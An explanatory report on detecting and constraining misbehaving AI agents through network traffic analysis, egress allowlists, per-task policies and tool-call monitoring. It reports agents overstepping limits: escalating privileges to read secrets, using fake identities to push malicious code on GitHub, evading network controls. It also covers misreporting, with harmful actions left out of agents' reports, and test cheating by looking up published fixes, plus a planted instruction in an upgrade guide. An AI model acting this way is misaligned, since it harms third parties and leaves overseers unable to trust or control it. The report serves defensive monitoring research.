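### How ANT was built

ANT contains 3,114 runs in which an agent worked on one of 20 tasks, such as fixing a bug, answering a factual question or booking a train. Seventeen of the tasks are harmless and come from public benchmarks. The other three make up the misuse scenario:

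- In malicious code generation, the agent writes programs that carry out known attack techniques.
- In sandbox evasion, it tries to run forbidden Python code in a restricted environment.
- In web penetration, it attacks Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate security flaws.

The researchers ran the agents on two cloud servers and gave each run its own virtual network to keep traffic from different runs separate. They recorded every packet, along with the agent's log of its model calls and tool calls. The step labels mentioned earlier come from these logs. The labels for one run against the shop included exploring the site, listing its programming interfaces and "SQL injection", an attack that slips database commands into a website's input. The researchers left out runs in which the agent only refused.

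The researchers tried 13 existing classification methods on this data. Five classify each flow in a run separately and then combine the results. The other eight come from research on recognising which website someone is visiting over an encrypted connection, and they treat a run's packets as one long sequence. All 13 used only packet headers, with the addresses masked, and features such as packet sizes, directions and times.

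The three tests were to determine whether a run was malicious, identify which of the five scenarios it belonged to, and classify a single step as one of 47 kinds of action. The third test covered only the eight sequence methods.

### Detecting malicious runs

The first test used 209 runs, of which 189 were harmless and 20 malicious. All 13 methods classified at least 90% of them correctly. However, a program that always answered "harmless" would classify 90.4% of the runs correctly without detecting any of the malicious ones. The table converts the published rates into numbers of runs for the seven methods whose results were published in enough detail.

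| Method | What it classifies | Accuracy | Malicious runs detected (of 20) | Harmless runs flagged (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless" | Nothing | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | Packet sequence | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | Single flows | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC | Single flows | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | Single flows | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | Single flows | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | Single flows | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
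| Deep Fingerprinting | Packet sequence | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

AWF made as many errors as the program that always answers "harmless", because its three false alarms offset its three detections. Seven of the 13 methods had a recall below 50%. Six are in the table, and the seventh must be Var-CNN, because the remaining six methods made too few errors to have missed more than half of the malicious runs. Tik-Tok had the highest accuracy, 98.1%, which means it made four errors in total and detected at least 16 of the 20 malicious runs.

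None of the flow methods detected more than six malicious runs, which may be partly due to how they combine results. Three of them classify a run by a majority vote of its flows, so a malicious run with 15 suspicious flows out of 40 is still classified as harmless. Li and colleagues also chose between ways of combining flows, and between versions of the sequence models, by their accuracy on a separate set of runs. When most runs are harmless, choosing by accuracy favours methods that seldom raise an alarm.

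### Why the web attacks were easier to detect

YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer each detected nearly all of the web penetration runs, which attacked the practice shop, and none of the other malicious runs. Each made five or six detections in total.

These attacks take place over the network. An agent that scans a site for weaknesses and tries one malicious input after another has to send each attempt to the site. The attempts affect the number, size and timing of the packets, which an observer can see even when the traffic is encrypted. The attacks that were easiest to detect on IoT devices, such as floods, also consisted of network traffic.

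When an agent writes malicious code, the harm is in the text of the model's replies, which encryption hides. A program that encrypts files for backup may be about as long as one that encrypts them for ransom, and may take an agent about as many model calls to write. If the two runs produced identical traffic, they would be behavioural twins.

In practice the runs differed slightly, and Tik-Tok and three other sequence methods did fairly well on all three kinds of misuse. Li and colleagues suggest that malicious runs differ from ordinary coding because the agent repeatedly tries to get past a restriction, calling the model again and changing strategy after each attempt. This is plausible for sandbox evasion, where an agent keeps failing and trying again, but less convincing for code generation, because an agent can write a malicious program without meeting any restriction.

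### Recognising harm or recognising the task

The sequence methods may instead have learned to recognise the three misuse tasks. The researchers split the runs at random within each task, so every task in the test set also appeared in training. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 problems, an average of nearly five runs each, and come from five combinations of agent and model. A classifier may therefore have been tested on a problem that another agent had attempted in the training data.

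Each task could have recognisable features unrelated to harm, such as the length of its instructions. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the directions of the first 5,000 packets in a run. If no packet exceeds the usual maximum of about 1,500 bytes, those packets hold at most 7.5 MB, which is less than the average run in any of the five scenarios. The classifier therefore probably judged many runs by their beginning, before the agent had done most of its work. A harder test would be to train the classifier on two kinds of misuse and check whether it detects the third.

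A classifier could also use other shortcuts. Some models refuse malicious requests more often than others, so leaving out refusals may have changed which agents produced the malicious runs. A classifier could then score well by recognising the agent. The attacks also ran in isolated containers, where network delays may be unusually short. Some of the harmless tasks used local services too, which makes delays less useful as a shortcut but may not rule them out.

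Masking the addresses was sensible, because a classifier could otherwise have memorised the address of the practice shop. But it means ANT tests only traffic shape. A real operator can usually see destinations too, and a connection to a server that criminals are known to use would be strong evidence even if its packets looked ordinary.

A further limitation is that every malicious run began with a malicious task from the researchers. ANT has no category for runs in which an agent received a legitimate task and then did harm, either because an attacker hijacked it or because of its own choices. Employers probably have more reason to worry about those cases than about staff who ask an agent for malware.

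### Ten malicious runs in ten thousand

Even if the test results held up elsewhere, most alarms would be false wherever misuse is rare. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month and 10 of them are malicious:

- The classifier detects 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 of the malicious runs on average, so eight or nine.
- It wrongly flags 0.011 × 9,990 ≈ 110 of the harmless ones.
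- Its precision is 8.5 / (8.5 + 110), or about 7%.

On the test set, where nearly one run in ten was malicious, its precision was 17/19, or 89%.

Both rates are also uncertain, because they come from so few runs. With 17 detections out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 62% to 97%. With two false alarms in 189 runs, the interval for the false positive rate is 0.1% to 3.8%, so the company might get between about 13 and 380 false alarms a month.

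The five flow methods raised no false alarms in the test, but their false positive rate may still be above zero. At a rate of 1.6%, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no false alarms in 189 runs, and this company would get 160 false alarms a month. The flow methods would also detect only two or three of the 10 malicious runs if the mix of misuse was the same as in ANT. They could still be worth using for an operator who is mainly worried about agents attacking websites.

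About 120 alarms a month is manageable if someone can check each one quickly. But the traffic contains very little information to help them, so they would need the agent's logs to find out what it had been asked to do and what it did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, which are records of a model's work, to find out whether its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed all of the flagged transcripts. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious.

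The first scan was much like a check of destinations, except that it used transcripts instead of packets. Nearly everything it flagged was harmless or much less serious than the four incidents. The second scan could narrow the results because it used the content of the transcripts. A company that had kept only traffic records could not have done this.

### Recognising scenarios and single steps

A classifier that recognised what an agent was doing could help even if it couldn't detect harm, because the operator could compare its output with the agent's assigned job. In ANT's second test, the 13 methods recognised the scenario with accuracies from 0.431 to 0.727. Always choosing the most common scenario, which was answering general questions, would give an accuracy of 0.344.

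The methods most often confused answering general questions with assessing scientific evidence. In both scenarios, an agent searches, reads and writes an answer. Across all 13 methods, 22.8% of general-question runs were misclassified as evidence assessment. If a company allowed an agent only to answer general questions and raised an alarm whenever the classifier chose another scenario, this confusion alone would cause about 228 false alarms per 1,000 harmless runs.

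Li and colleagues also retrained the eight sequence methods on parts of the traffic. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when they used only the model calls and fell by 4.3 points when they left the model calls out. Removing the other traffic may help because most of these methods use only a limited number of packets, so a large download can push later model calls past that limit. To isolate the model calls, an observer first has to know which connections carry them, normally from the destination.

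The third test, on single steps, was harder. Accuracy ranged from 0.355 to 0.462 over 2,101 steps. A program that always answered "search", the most common kind of step, would have scored 0.25.

The ten most common kinds of step made up 72% of the steps in the test but at least 91% of each method's correct answers, so no method can have correctly classified more than about 15% of the other steps. All the kinds specific to attacks are among these rarer ones. The test included 50 SQL injections, but only eight steps that probed a sandbox, five attempts to exploit a flaw and two attempts to bypass a restriction. With so few examples, the test cannot show how well any method recognises most of these attacks.

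The researchers also used the agents' logs, which a network observer would not have, to divide each recording into steps for the classifier. An observer would have to work out where each step began and ended from the traffic alone, and errors there would probably reduce accuracy further.

### Harm through ordinary destinations

ANT leaves open whether an agent's destinations would reveal harm that the shape of its traffic does not. Two other studies looked at where agents connected, or tried to connect, when they did something they shouldn't.

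In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file, and then introduced errors, such as a missing file or a website that returned an error. Nobody tried to trick the agents or asked for anything harmful. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such errors, the agent still did something the researchers rated as medium or high in severity, such as searching through unrelated files or giving itself extra privileges. Agents left about half of these actions out of their reports to the user.

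The researchers then audited the outbound connections from these runs. The agents had most often contacted GitHub, Bing and Archive.org, a library of old web pages. A coding or research agent could easily visit all three during normal work, so an allowlist that permitted them would have stopped few of these connections. But the paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how many connections went elsewhere.

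In one trial run, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it located the researcher's GitHub account and collected every text file in the public projects there. One file contained test questions for AI safety research, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged the account the agent was using, and OpenAI blocked it. A list of destinations would have included GitHub, a familiar site, but could not have shown which files the agent read.

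The audit found no unauthorised contact with third parties. But when the researchers read the agents' logs, they counted 192 instances of such contact by agents running GPT-5, including collecting contact details and drafting or sending emails. The results don't conflict, because the email tool only simulated sending and no message left the computer. With a real email tool, the messages would probably have gone through the user's normal mail server.

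Other harmful actions required traffic only to the model provider. In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It found that it had administrator rights and used them to print the computer's environment settings, which contained the secret value from the file and the researchers' OpenAI key. An observer at the gateway would probably have seen just a few more model calls, one of them slightly larger than usual.

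The length of a run may be a better clue. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without them, and runs with harmful behaviour were longer on average than other runs with errors. An observer could estimate the number of steps by counting model calls. But a run may also be long because the task is hard. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that stopping agents after a certain number of steps could not prevent harm without making the agents much less useful.

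The second study, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), looked for cheating. It tested base models, which are language models not yet trained to be assistants. Six models attempted 500 programming problems eight times each, for 24,000 runs in total. The problems were real bugs with published fixes, so a model with internet access might look up the answer.

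To check for this, the researchers scanned the commands the models wrote. They found attempts to use the network in 144 runs (0.6%). In 17 of these, the model appeared to be looking for the published fix, and in 41 it was looking for documentation.

These tasks needed so little network access that a very simple traffic rule would have worked reasonably well. An alarm for any outside connection would have gone off in up to 144 runs and been correct in 17, a precision of about 12%. Separating the 17 from the 41 would have been much harder with traffic alone. A project's documentation and the fix for a bug may both be on GitHub. Encryption hides which page a program requests, but the command often contains the full address.

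Reading commands can miss activity too, because a command can start a program that opens connections not listed in the command. A traffic record would include those connections. An operator who keeps both records can also look for connections that can't be traced to any command.

### What traffic showed in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. The agents' task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had open internet access to download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious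 code to a public software project on GitHub and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

Network traffic led to the discovery. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious submission, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

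However, the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Much of it took place on GitHub, and the agent also sent messages and files through an online file-transfer service. A traffic profile of the test machines would probably have treated GitHub as normal, since agents that need security tools often download them there. Creating an account, posting a comment and submitting malicious code are all encrypted exchanges with the same site, and none requires much data.

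An operator who checked every new destination might have noticed the file-transfer service earlier. But agents with open internet access and a hard problem are likely to contact many new destinations, so this one would have been easy to overlook. Tor was a much clearer signal because few programs have an ordinary reason to use it. An agent that used only common services would have been harder to detect this way.

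The incident is therefore good evidence that traffic monitoring can prompt an investigation, but we can learn little from it about how reliable such monitoring is. AISI does not report how many other alerts its monitoring raised in those weeks. Staff found the full set of 19 actions by scanning and reading transcripts. AISI attributes the delay partly to the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

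Two further reports followed in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI (2026) investigated why the model behaved as it did. Its researchers recreated the test in simulation and gave the details in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

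No traffic profile could have shown any of this, because the packets are the same whatever the model's reasoning. But traffic can show whether a connection stayed inside the simulated network or went to the real internet. Whoever runs such a test can check this without trusting the model's account of its situation.

That check would have been especially useful in the four incidents that Anthropic found among its own tests. In these incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The correct baseline was no outside traffic, except perhaps model calls, so the first connection to any other public address would have been enough to raise an alarm.

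Anthropic instead had to work out afterwards which tests had been connected to the internet. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others from tests that also had access. One of those contained the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August. A log of outgoing connections at the edge of the test network could have shown directly which tests were connected.

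## Which network controls suit an agent whose tasks change?

A firewall that blocked all outside traffic would have kept Anthropic's test agents off the internet. Unlike a baseline, such a rule defines what an agent may do, and it can be easier to write when traffic varies a lot. An operator may not know which websites a coding assistant will visit next week but still be sure that it doesn't need to contact a bank.

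### Default-deny egress

Under default-deny egress, a firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those made by a proxy, a program that connects to other services on an agent's behalf. It works as follows:

1. The agent, or a program it has started, asks the proxy for a connection to a named host.
2. The proxy compares the name and port with an allowlist.
3. If it finds a match, it looks up the address, opens the connection and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it returns an error.
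4. The firewall drops any connection that tries to go around the proxy.

Encrypted DNS doesn't hide the destination here, because the program has to tell the proxy which host it wants.

The list should contain names rather than IP addresses. Microsoft warns that GitHub and the main package registries use large address ranges that change often, so an outdated list of addresses breaks the agent. But a permitted name can still lead to a forbidden destination. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) introduces SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents. Its proxy rejects a permitted name if it leads to an internal address or if the TLS handshake names a different host. The system in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) also checks every redirect, since a permitted site can redirect a program to one that isn't on the list.

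Microsoft added controls of this kind to its Foundry agent platform in September 2026, as a preview not intended for production use. In *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, Imam (2026) demonstrates them with an invoice agent that needs only a finance service and a vendor service. The danger is that an invoice might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or that a software library might contact a server the developer didn't expect.

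The operator first writes a policy with two "allow" rules, one for each exact hostname, and "deny" as the default. The policy starts in audit mode so the operator can observe the agent's calls in a test environment. The operator then switches to enforced mode and tests one connection that should work and one that should fail. Foundry separately permits the connections its own platform needs, so the "deny" default doesn't block them.

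The policy is part of the agent's definition on the platform, not its code. Imam points out that a check inside one piece of networking code protects only the calls that use that code. A new library could accidentally bypass the check.

Like the recording period for a learned baseline, audit mode can log connections to an attacker's server or miss a rare but legitimate connection. The log is most useful for finding mistakes in a list that someone has already worked out from the agent's job.

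Any allowlist has the limit that a permitted service can still carry data that should not leave.

### How coding agents cope with restrictions

Two hostnames may be enough for an invoice agent, but a coding agent needs many more. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hinder such agents. They tested 12 models, each with software that lets it act as an agent, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming and system-administration problems. Every agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

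- At the open level, the agent had administrator ("root") rights, full internet access and permission to change any file.
- At the middle level, it lost its administrator rights.
- At the strictest level, it could also reach only 205 domains through a proxy and write to only a few folders, and further limits stopped it from regaining privileges.

The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. An agent that requested a blocked site simply received an error.

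At the strictest level, the success rates of all 12 agents fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost, so an operator who looked at only one of these measures could easily choose the wrong model.

Most of the drop in success probably had little to do with the network. On the 82 tasks that remained possible at every level, the average success rate was 72.5% at the open level, 66.9% at the middle level and 65.1% at the strictest. Losing administrator rights therefore accounts for 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop, and the allowlist, the protected folders and the other limits account for the remaining 1.8. Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level, but only one because of the allowlist alone.

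The small effect is surprising because the allowlist fitted the tasks poorly. Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from the default list for Claude Code on the web and deliberately added no domains for particular tasks. The benchmark's own solutions to 36 of the tasks needed a total of 30 outside domains, and the allowlist included only nine of them. But the agents could usually find another source. For example, if the usual site for R programming language packages was blocked, they could get the same packages from a permitted site.

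But finding another way takes time and money. The researchers ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't download it.

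Agents also kept trying blocked sites. Of 2,051 strict-level runs with complete records, 500 included at least one blocked connection, and those 500 averaged 10.5 each. Nobody was attacking these agents, so an operator who treated every blocked connection as a sign of hijacking would have had about 5,250 false alarms, or 2.6 per run across all 2,051.

The same persistence makes it important to secure the permitted services. Houlamy and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network controls through flaws in a package mirror they were allowed to use.

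These results come from one benchmark, and Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions reduced the agents' success, not how many attacks they would stop. The researchers also replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. The agents' success rate fell by only 2 points on the 50 tasks where these solutions still worked, compared with 15.8 points on the 32 tasks that needed a new one. This suggests an easy check before deployment. A company could replay some of its past work under a proposed policy to see where its agents would struggle.

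### A policy for each task

A list of 205 domains is long because it has to cover every programming task. Most tasks need only a few of those domains, so a policy for one task could leave out the rest.

Choosing network controls is easiest when someone knows the task in advance. In SplitBench, each task comes with its own allowlist. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes rules that can also match the path and type of a request. For some bug-fixing tasks, the public registry offered later versions of the same program, which already contained the fix. The policy therefore had to block that program and its copies before permitting the rest of the registry, which a list of hostnames could not have done.

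To check URL paths, the proxy must read requests inside the encrypted connection. An operator who controls the agent's computer can allow this by making the computer trust the proxy's certificate.

For an assistant that takes requests all day, nobody has time to write each policy by hand. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), who work at Google, propose in *Contextual Agent Security* that a language model should write it. Their system, Conseca, is the nearest equivalent of a MUD file for agents, although its policies last for one task and cover tool calls rather than network connections:

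1. A user gives the agent a task.
2. Before the agent starts, a separate language model receives the request, descriptions of the tools and some trusted context, such as the user's name and the names of files. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or other material that an attacker could have written.
3. This model writes a policy that states which tool calls the task may involve, with what details, and why.
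4. Ordinary code checks every call the agent proposes against the policy. If it blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to find unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send emails with "urgent" in the subject line from Alice's account to work addresses, but not delete anything. A malicious email could still cause the agent to try to delete the inbox, but it couldn't change the policy.

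Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Average tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The evidence for the last column is limited to one planted email, which asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded those messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

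That exception shows a basic problem with this approach. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model that writes the policy can't determine which actions to permit, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes that developers, or a language model they use, write policies for different user intentions before run time. This gives people time to check the policies, but it works only if the developers or the model anticipate what users will want.

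### A later test of task policies

Tsai and Bagdasarian continued this work with other researchers in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a list of permitted tools is too coarse. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent needs one tool to read past payments and another to send money, but a list that permits both would also let it send any amount to anyone.

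A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the payments first, then send money only to someone listed there, and only the amount that person sent. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy permits only opening the list. Sapien writes the rest of the policy after the agent has fetched the list. Tiffany and colleagues consider this safe because the user has chosen to take instructions from the list. But anyone who can edit the list can also change what the agent may do.

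Sapien was tested on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. The test checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out.

| Test | List of permitted tools for each task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks on short tasks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
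| Toolathlon, 212 attacks on longer tasks | 32% | 65% |

The ranges cover four models, and the second row covers one. The simple list did badly on Toolathlon because the researchers designed those attacks to use the tools the user's task required. Even Sapien left about 75 of the 212 attacks possible.

With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without a policy. When a policy blocked legitimate work, it was often because the policy model had incorrectly predicted data it had no access to. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

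The researchers made Toolathlon easier to protect by removing a tool that runs any Python program and requiring detailed rules for terminal commands. A coding agent usually needs to run programs freely. A policy on tool calls can't easily restrict what those programs do, but a network policy can at least limit where they connect.

### An example policy for a dependency update

An invented example shows how a network policy for one task might work. A developer tells a coding agent, "Move our app to version 3 of plotkit and get the tests to pass." Plotkit is a library that draws charts. The policy model receives this request and the company's list of approved registries and documentation sites, and proposes the following:

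| Destination (port 443 only) | Permitted requests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| models.example | Model calls | The agent can't work without its model |
| packages.example | Downloads | Version 3 and the packages it depends on |
| docs.plotkit.example | Reading pages | The upgrade guide |
| Anything else | None | The task doesn't call for it |

Ordinary code checks that each destination is on the company's list, and the proxy starts to enforce the policy before the agent reads anything. The policy expires when the task ends. Several things might happen during the task:

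- The agent downloads plotkit 3, and the proxy permits it.
- The registry redirects a download to files.example. The proxy blocks it because nobody listed that host, so the company has to add it. MUD files have the same problem.
- The upgrade guide contains a planted instruction to upload the project's settings to check.example. The agent obeys, but the proxy blocks the connection. Nothing in the guide can change the policy.
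- The guide also links to a genuine conversion script on tools.example. The proxy blocks this too, because it can't tell a helpful link from a harmful one.

In the last case, the agent could ask the developer for permission. In *Names Are Not Objects*, a reviewer sees exactly what the agent wants to do, and an approval works only once and expires after ten minutes. If the developer had to approve 20 links a day, though, they would probably stop reading the requests.

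The wording of the request also matters. If the developer had written "do whatever the upgrade guide says", a system like Sapien might have based the policy on the guide, including the planted instruction.

This policy uses the task in line with the mixture argument. Conseca and Sapien support the general idea, but neither study tested policies on network destinations, so it is unclear how often such a policy would block legitimate work.

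### Judging each action as it happens

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to allow each of a coding agent's actions when it occurs, instead of fixing the whole policy beforehand. The system intercepts the agent's network requests and system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. Fixed rules cover the common cases. For the others, a language model assesses whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it, and the system reuses these decisions when the same action recurs.

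In one example, a tool called validate_patch checks a change to a program as advertised but also secretly deletes a system file. The agent's log shows only a normal tool call and result. AgentBouncer intercepts and blocks the deletion but lets the rest of the tool run.

The researchers tested 340 attacks that used planted instructions, malicious tools, harmful scripts or harmful code in the project itself. Of these, 338 succeeded without protection and 36 succeeded with AgentBouncer. The agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before (73% compared with 71%), but each task took 47 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0036.

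The results are strong, and the method needs no list of destinations. However, the deciding model also reads the agent's own reason for each tool call. A hijacked agent might persuade it with a false reason, which would have no effect on a fixed allowlist. An operator could use both, with the allowlist limiting which destinations the agent can reach and the model judging the calls within that limit.

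### Which agent sent the traffic?

A policy for one task works only if the proxy can identify which agent sent a request. If a coding agent may use the package registry and a personal assistant on the same laptop may not, the proxy can't tell them apart by IP address because they share one.

Three proposals from July 2026 address this problem. All are drafts submitted to the IETF, not standards, and they set out requirements but report no test results.

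*Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each running agent before it gets general network access. The agent would prove its identity with a secret key. The network would then tie that identity to something that other programs on the computer can't use, such as a separate virtual network connection. A process name or port number isn't enough, because other software can copy it. The permission would expire, and a restarted agent would not inherit it automatically.

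The draft also covers agents that share a gateway. The gateway may send several agents' requests through one connection, so it has to track which agent made each request. Otherwise an outside service can verify the gateway but not the agent behind it.

The draft *Agent Gateway Policy Control Model* (Zhao, Pang and Zhang, 2026) covers policies such as "limit agent A to 10 Mbit/s". To apply such a policy, the gateway must translate "agent A" into the address or connection the agent is currently using, which can change. Under the draft, a gateway must not claim to enforce a policy for one agent unless it can distinguish that agent's traffic from its neighbours'. It must also report whether each policy is in force, because a rule tied to an old address may do nothing or restrict the wrong agent.

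The third draft, *Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control*, by Shang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), concerns large company networks. Many older services can't check an agent's identity, so network devices on the path to those services would limit each agent to what its task requires. The draft also applies this idea to homes, where an internet provider might enforce broad limits for individual agents. The provider would need some information about what each agent is doing, which could reveal a household's habits. The draft therefore recommends giving providers only broad categories of activity, or enforcing the limits on the home router.

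Operators who control the computers don't have to wait for these standards. They can run each agent in its own container or virtual machine with a separate network connection. SplitBench gives each agent a private network with at most two exits, one to the proxy and one to a relay for model calls. The relay adds the key for the model service, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere. Any request that reaches the proxy from that network must come from the agent or something it started.

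### Matching connections to tool calls

An operator who knows which agent made a connection may also want to know why. The agent's log can help, but it may omit what the agent's scripts do, as *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes. *AgentSight* (2025) therefore combines evidence of the agent's intent with records of system actions.

In the plotkit example, the combined record might look like this:

| Time | Agent's log | Proxy's log |
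|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Runs the command to install plotkit 3 | |
| 10:02:11 | | Download from packages.example |
| 10:02:14 | | Blocked connection to stats.example |
| 10:02:20 | Installation finished without errors | |

The agent's log shows no problem. The proxy's log shows a blocked connection, but many blocked connections are harmless. Together, the two logs suggest that a package tried to contact an outside server during installation, so someone should inspect the package rather than the agent's instructions.

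Matching records by time is unreliable when several agents or programs are active at once. *AgentLoupe* (2026) instead creates a label when the agent sends a prompt to its model. The operating system attaches this label to whatever the agent then uses, so the operator can trace a later connection back to the prompt.

### Detecting unusual tool calls

Tool-call logs can also reveal unusual behaviour without traffic data. *TraceAegis* learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls and the conditions under which each one occurs. It needs only the tools' inputs and outputs, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. In the clinic example, the agent normally looks up a patient's symptoms before it recommends a department. TraceAegis flags a run that skips the lookup, and one that follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

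The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests, with 300 abnormal runs for each. The results depended on which language model judged the runs. With the best model for the clinic agent, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of abnormal runs with a precision of 96.7%. The published figures imply that half of the test runs were abnormal and that the false positive rate was about 3.3%. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 ordinary runs a day would get about 33 false alarms. For purchase requests, the false positive rate was about 6% with the model that had the highest F1.

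A separate test at a technology company used an agent that looks for security flaws in five fixed steps. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks that disturbed the order or conditions of those steps. One attack swapped the last two steps and replaced a link to some code with a script that opened an outside connection. A default-deny proxy would probably have blocked that connection, but it couldn't have detected the swapped steps.

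These agents all had fixed workflows, so the method would probably raise many more false alarms on a coding assistant.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection relies less on a fixed order. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical models first scan all of an agent's sessions. A language model then examines the unusual ones, and a further layer analyses individual tool calls. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up inventory items for a user, who keeps asking for the next 100 until they have the whole catalogue. Every call is legitimate and goes to the usual database, so an allowlist would permit them all.

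The service analyses sessions after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't block an action either. It works only for agents that run on Google's platform and use its development kit. It also requires logs of users' prompts and the agent's replies, which may be more sensitive than any traffic record. Google was offering the service as a private preview in September 2026, and its overview gives no detection or false alarm rates.

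A reasonable arrangement for an agent whose tasks change is a private network connection, a short permanent allowlist for services such as the model provider, and temporary additions to the list for each task. The other controls can help with actions that use permitted services.

| Control | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with a fixed allowlist | May this agent ever contact this service? | Hostnames and ports |
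| Proxy with rules on paths and request types | May it make this particular request? | Decrypted requests |
| Policy for each task | Does this task call for this destination or tool? | The user's request and trusted context |
| AgentBouncer | Is this action safe and necessary for the task? | System calls, network requests, the task, and the agent's tool calls and reasons |
| Separate network connection for each agent | Which agent sent this traffic? | A container, virtual machine or verified identity for each agent |
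| Combined traffic and tool-call logs | What caused this connection? | Both logs, with accurate times or shared labels |
| TraceAegis | Does this run break the agent's usual order or conditions? | Tool inputs and outputs, including many normal runs |
| Google's Agent Anomaly Detection | Is this session suspicious, even though each call is permitted? | Prompts, replies and tool calls |
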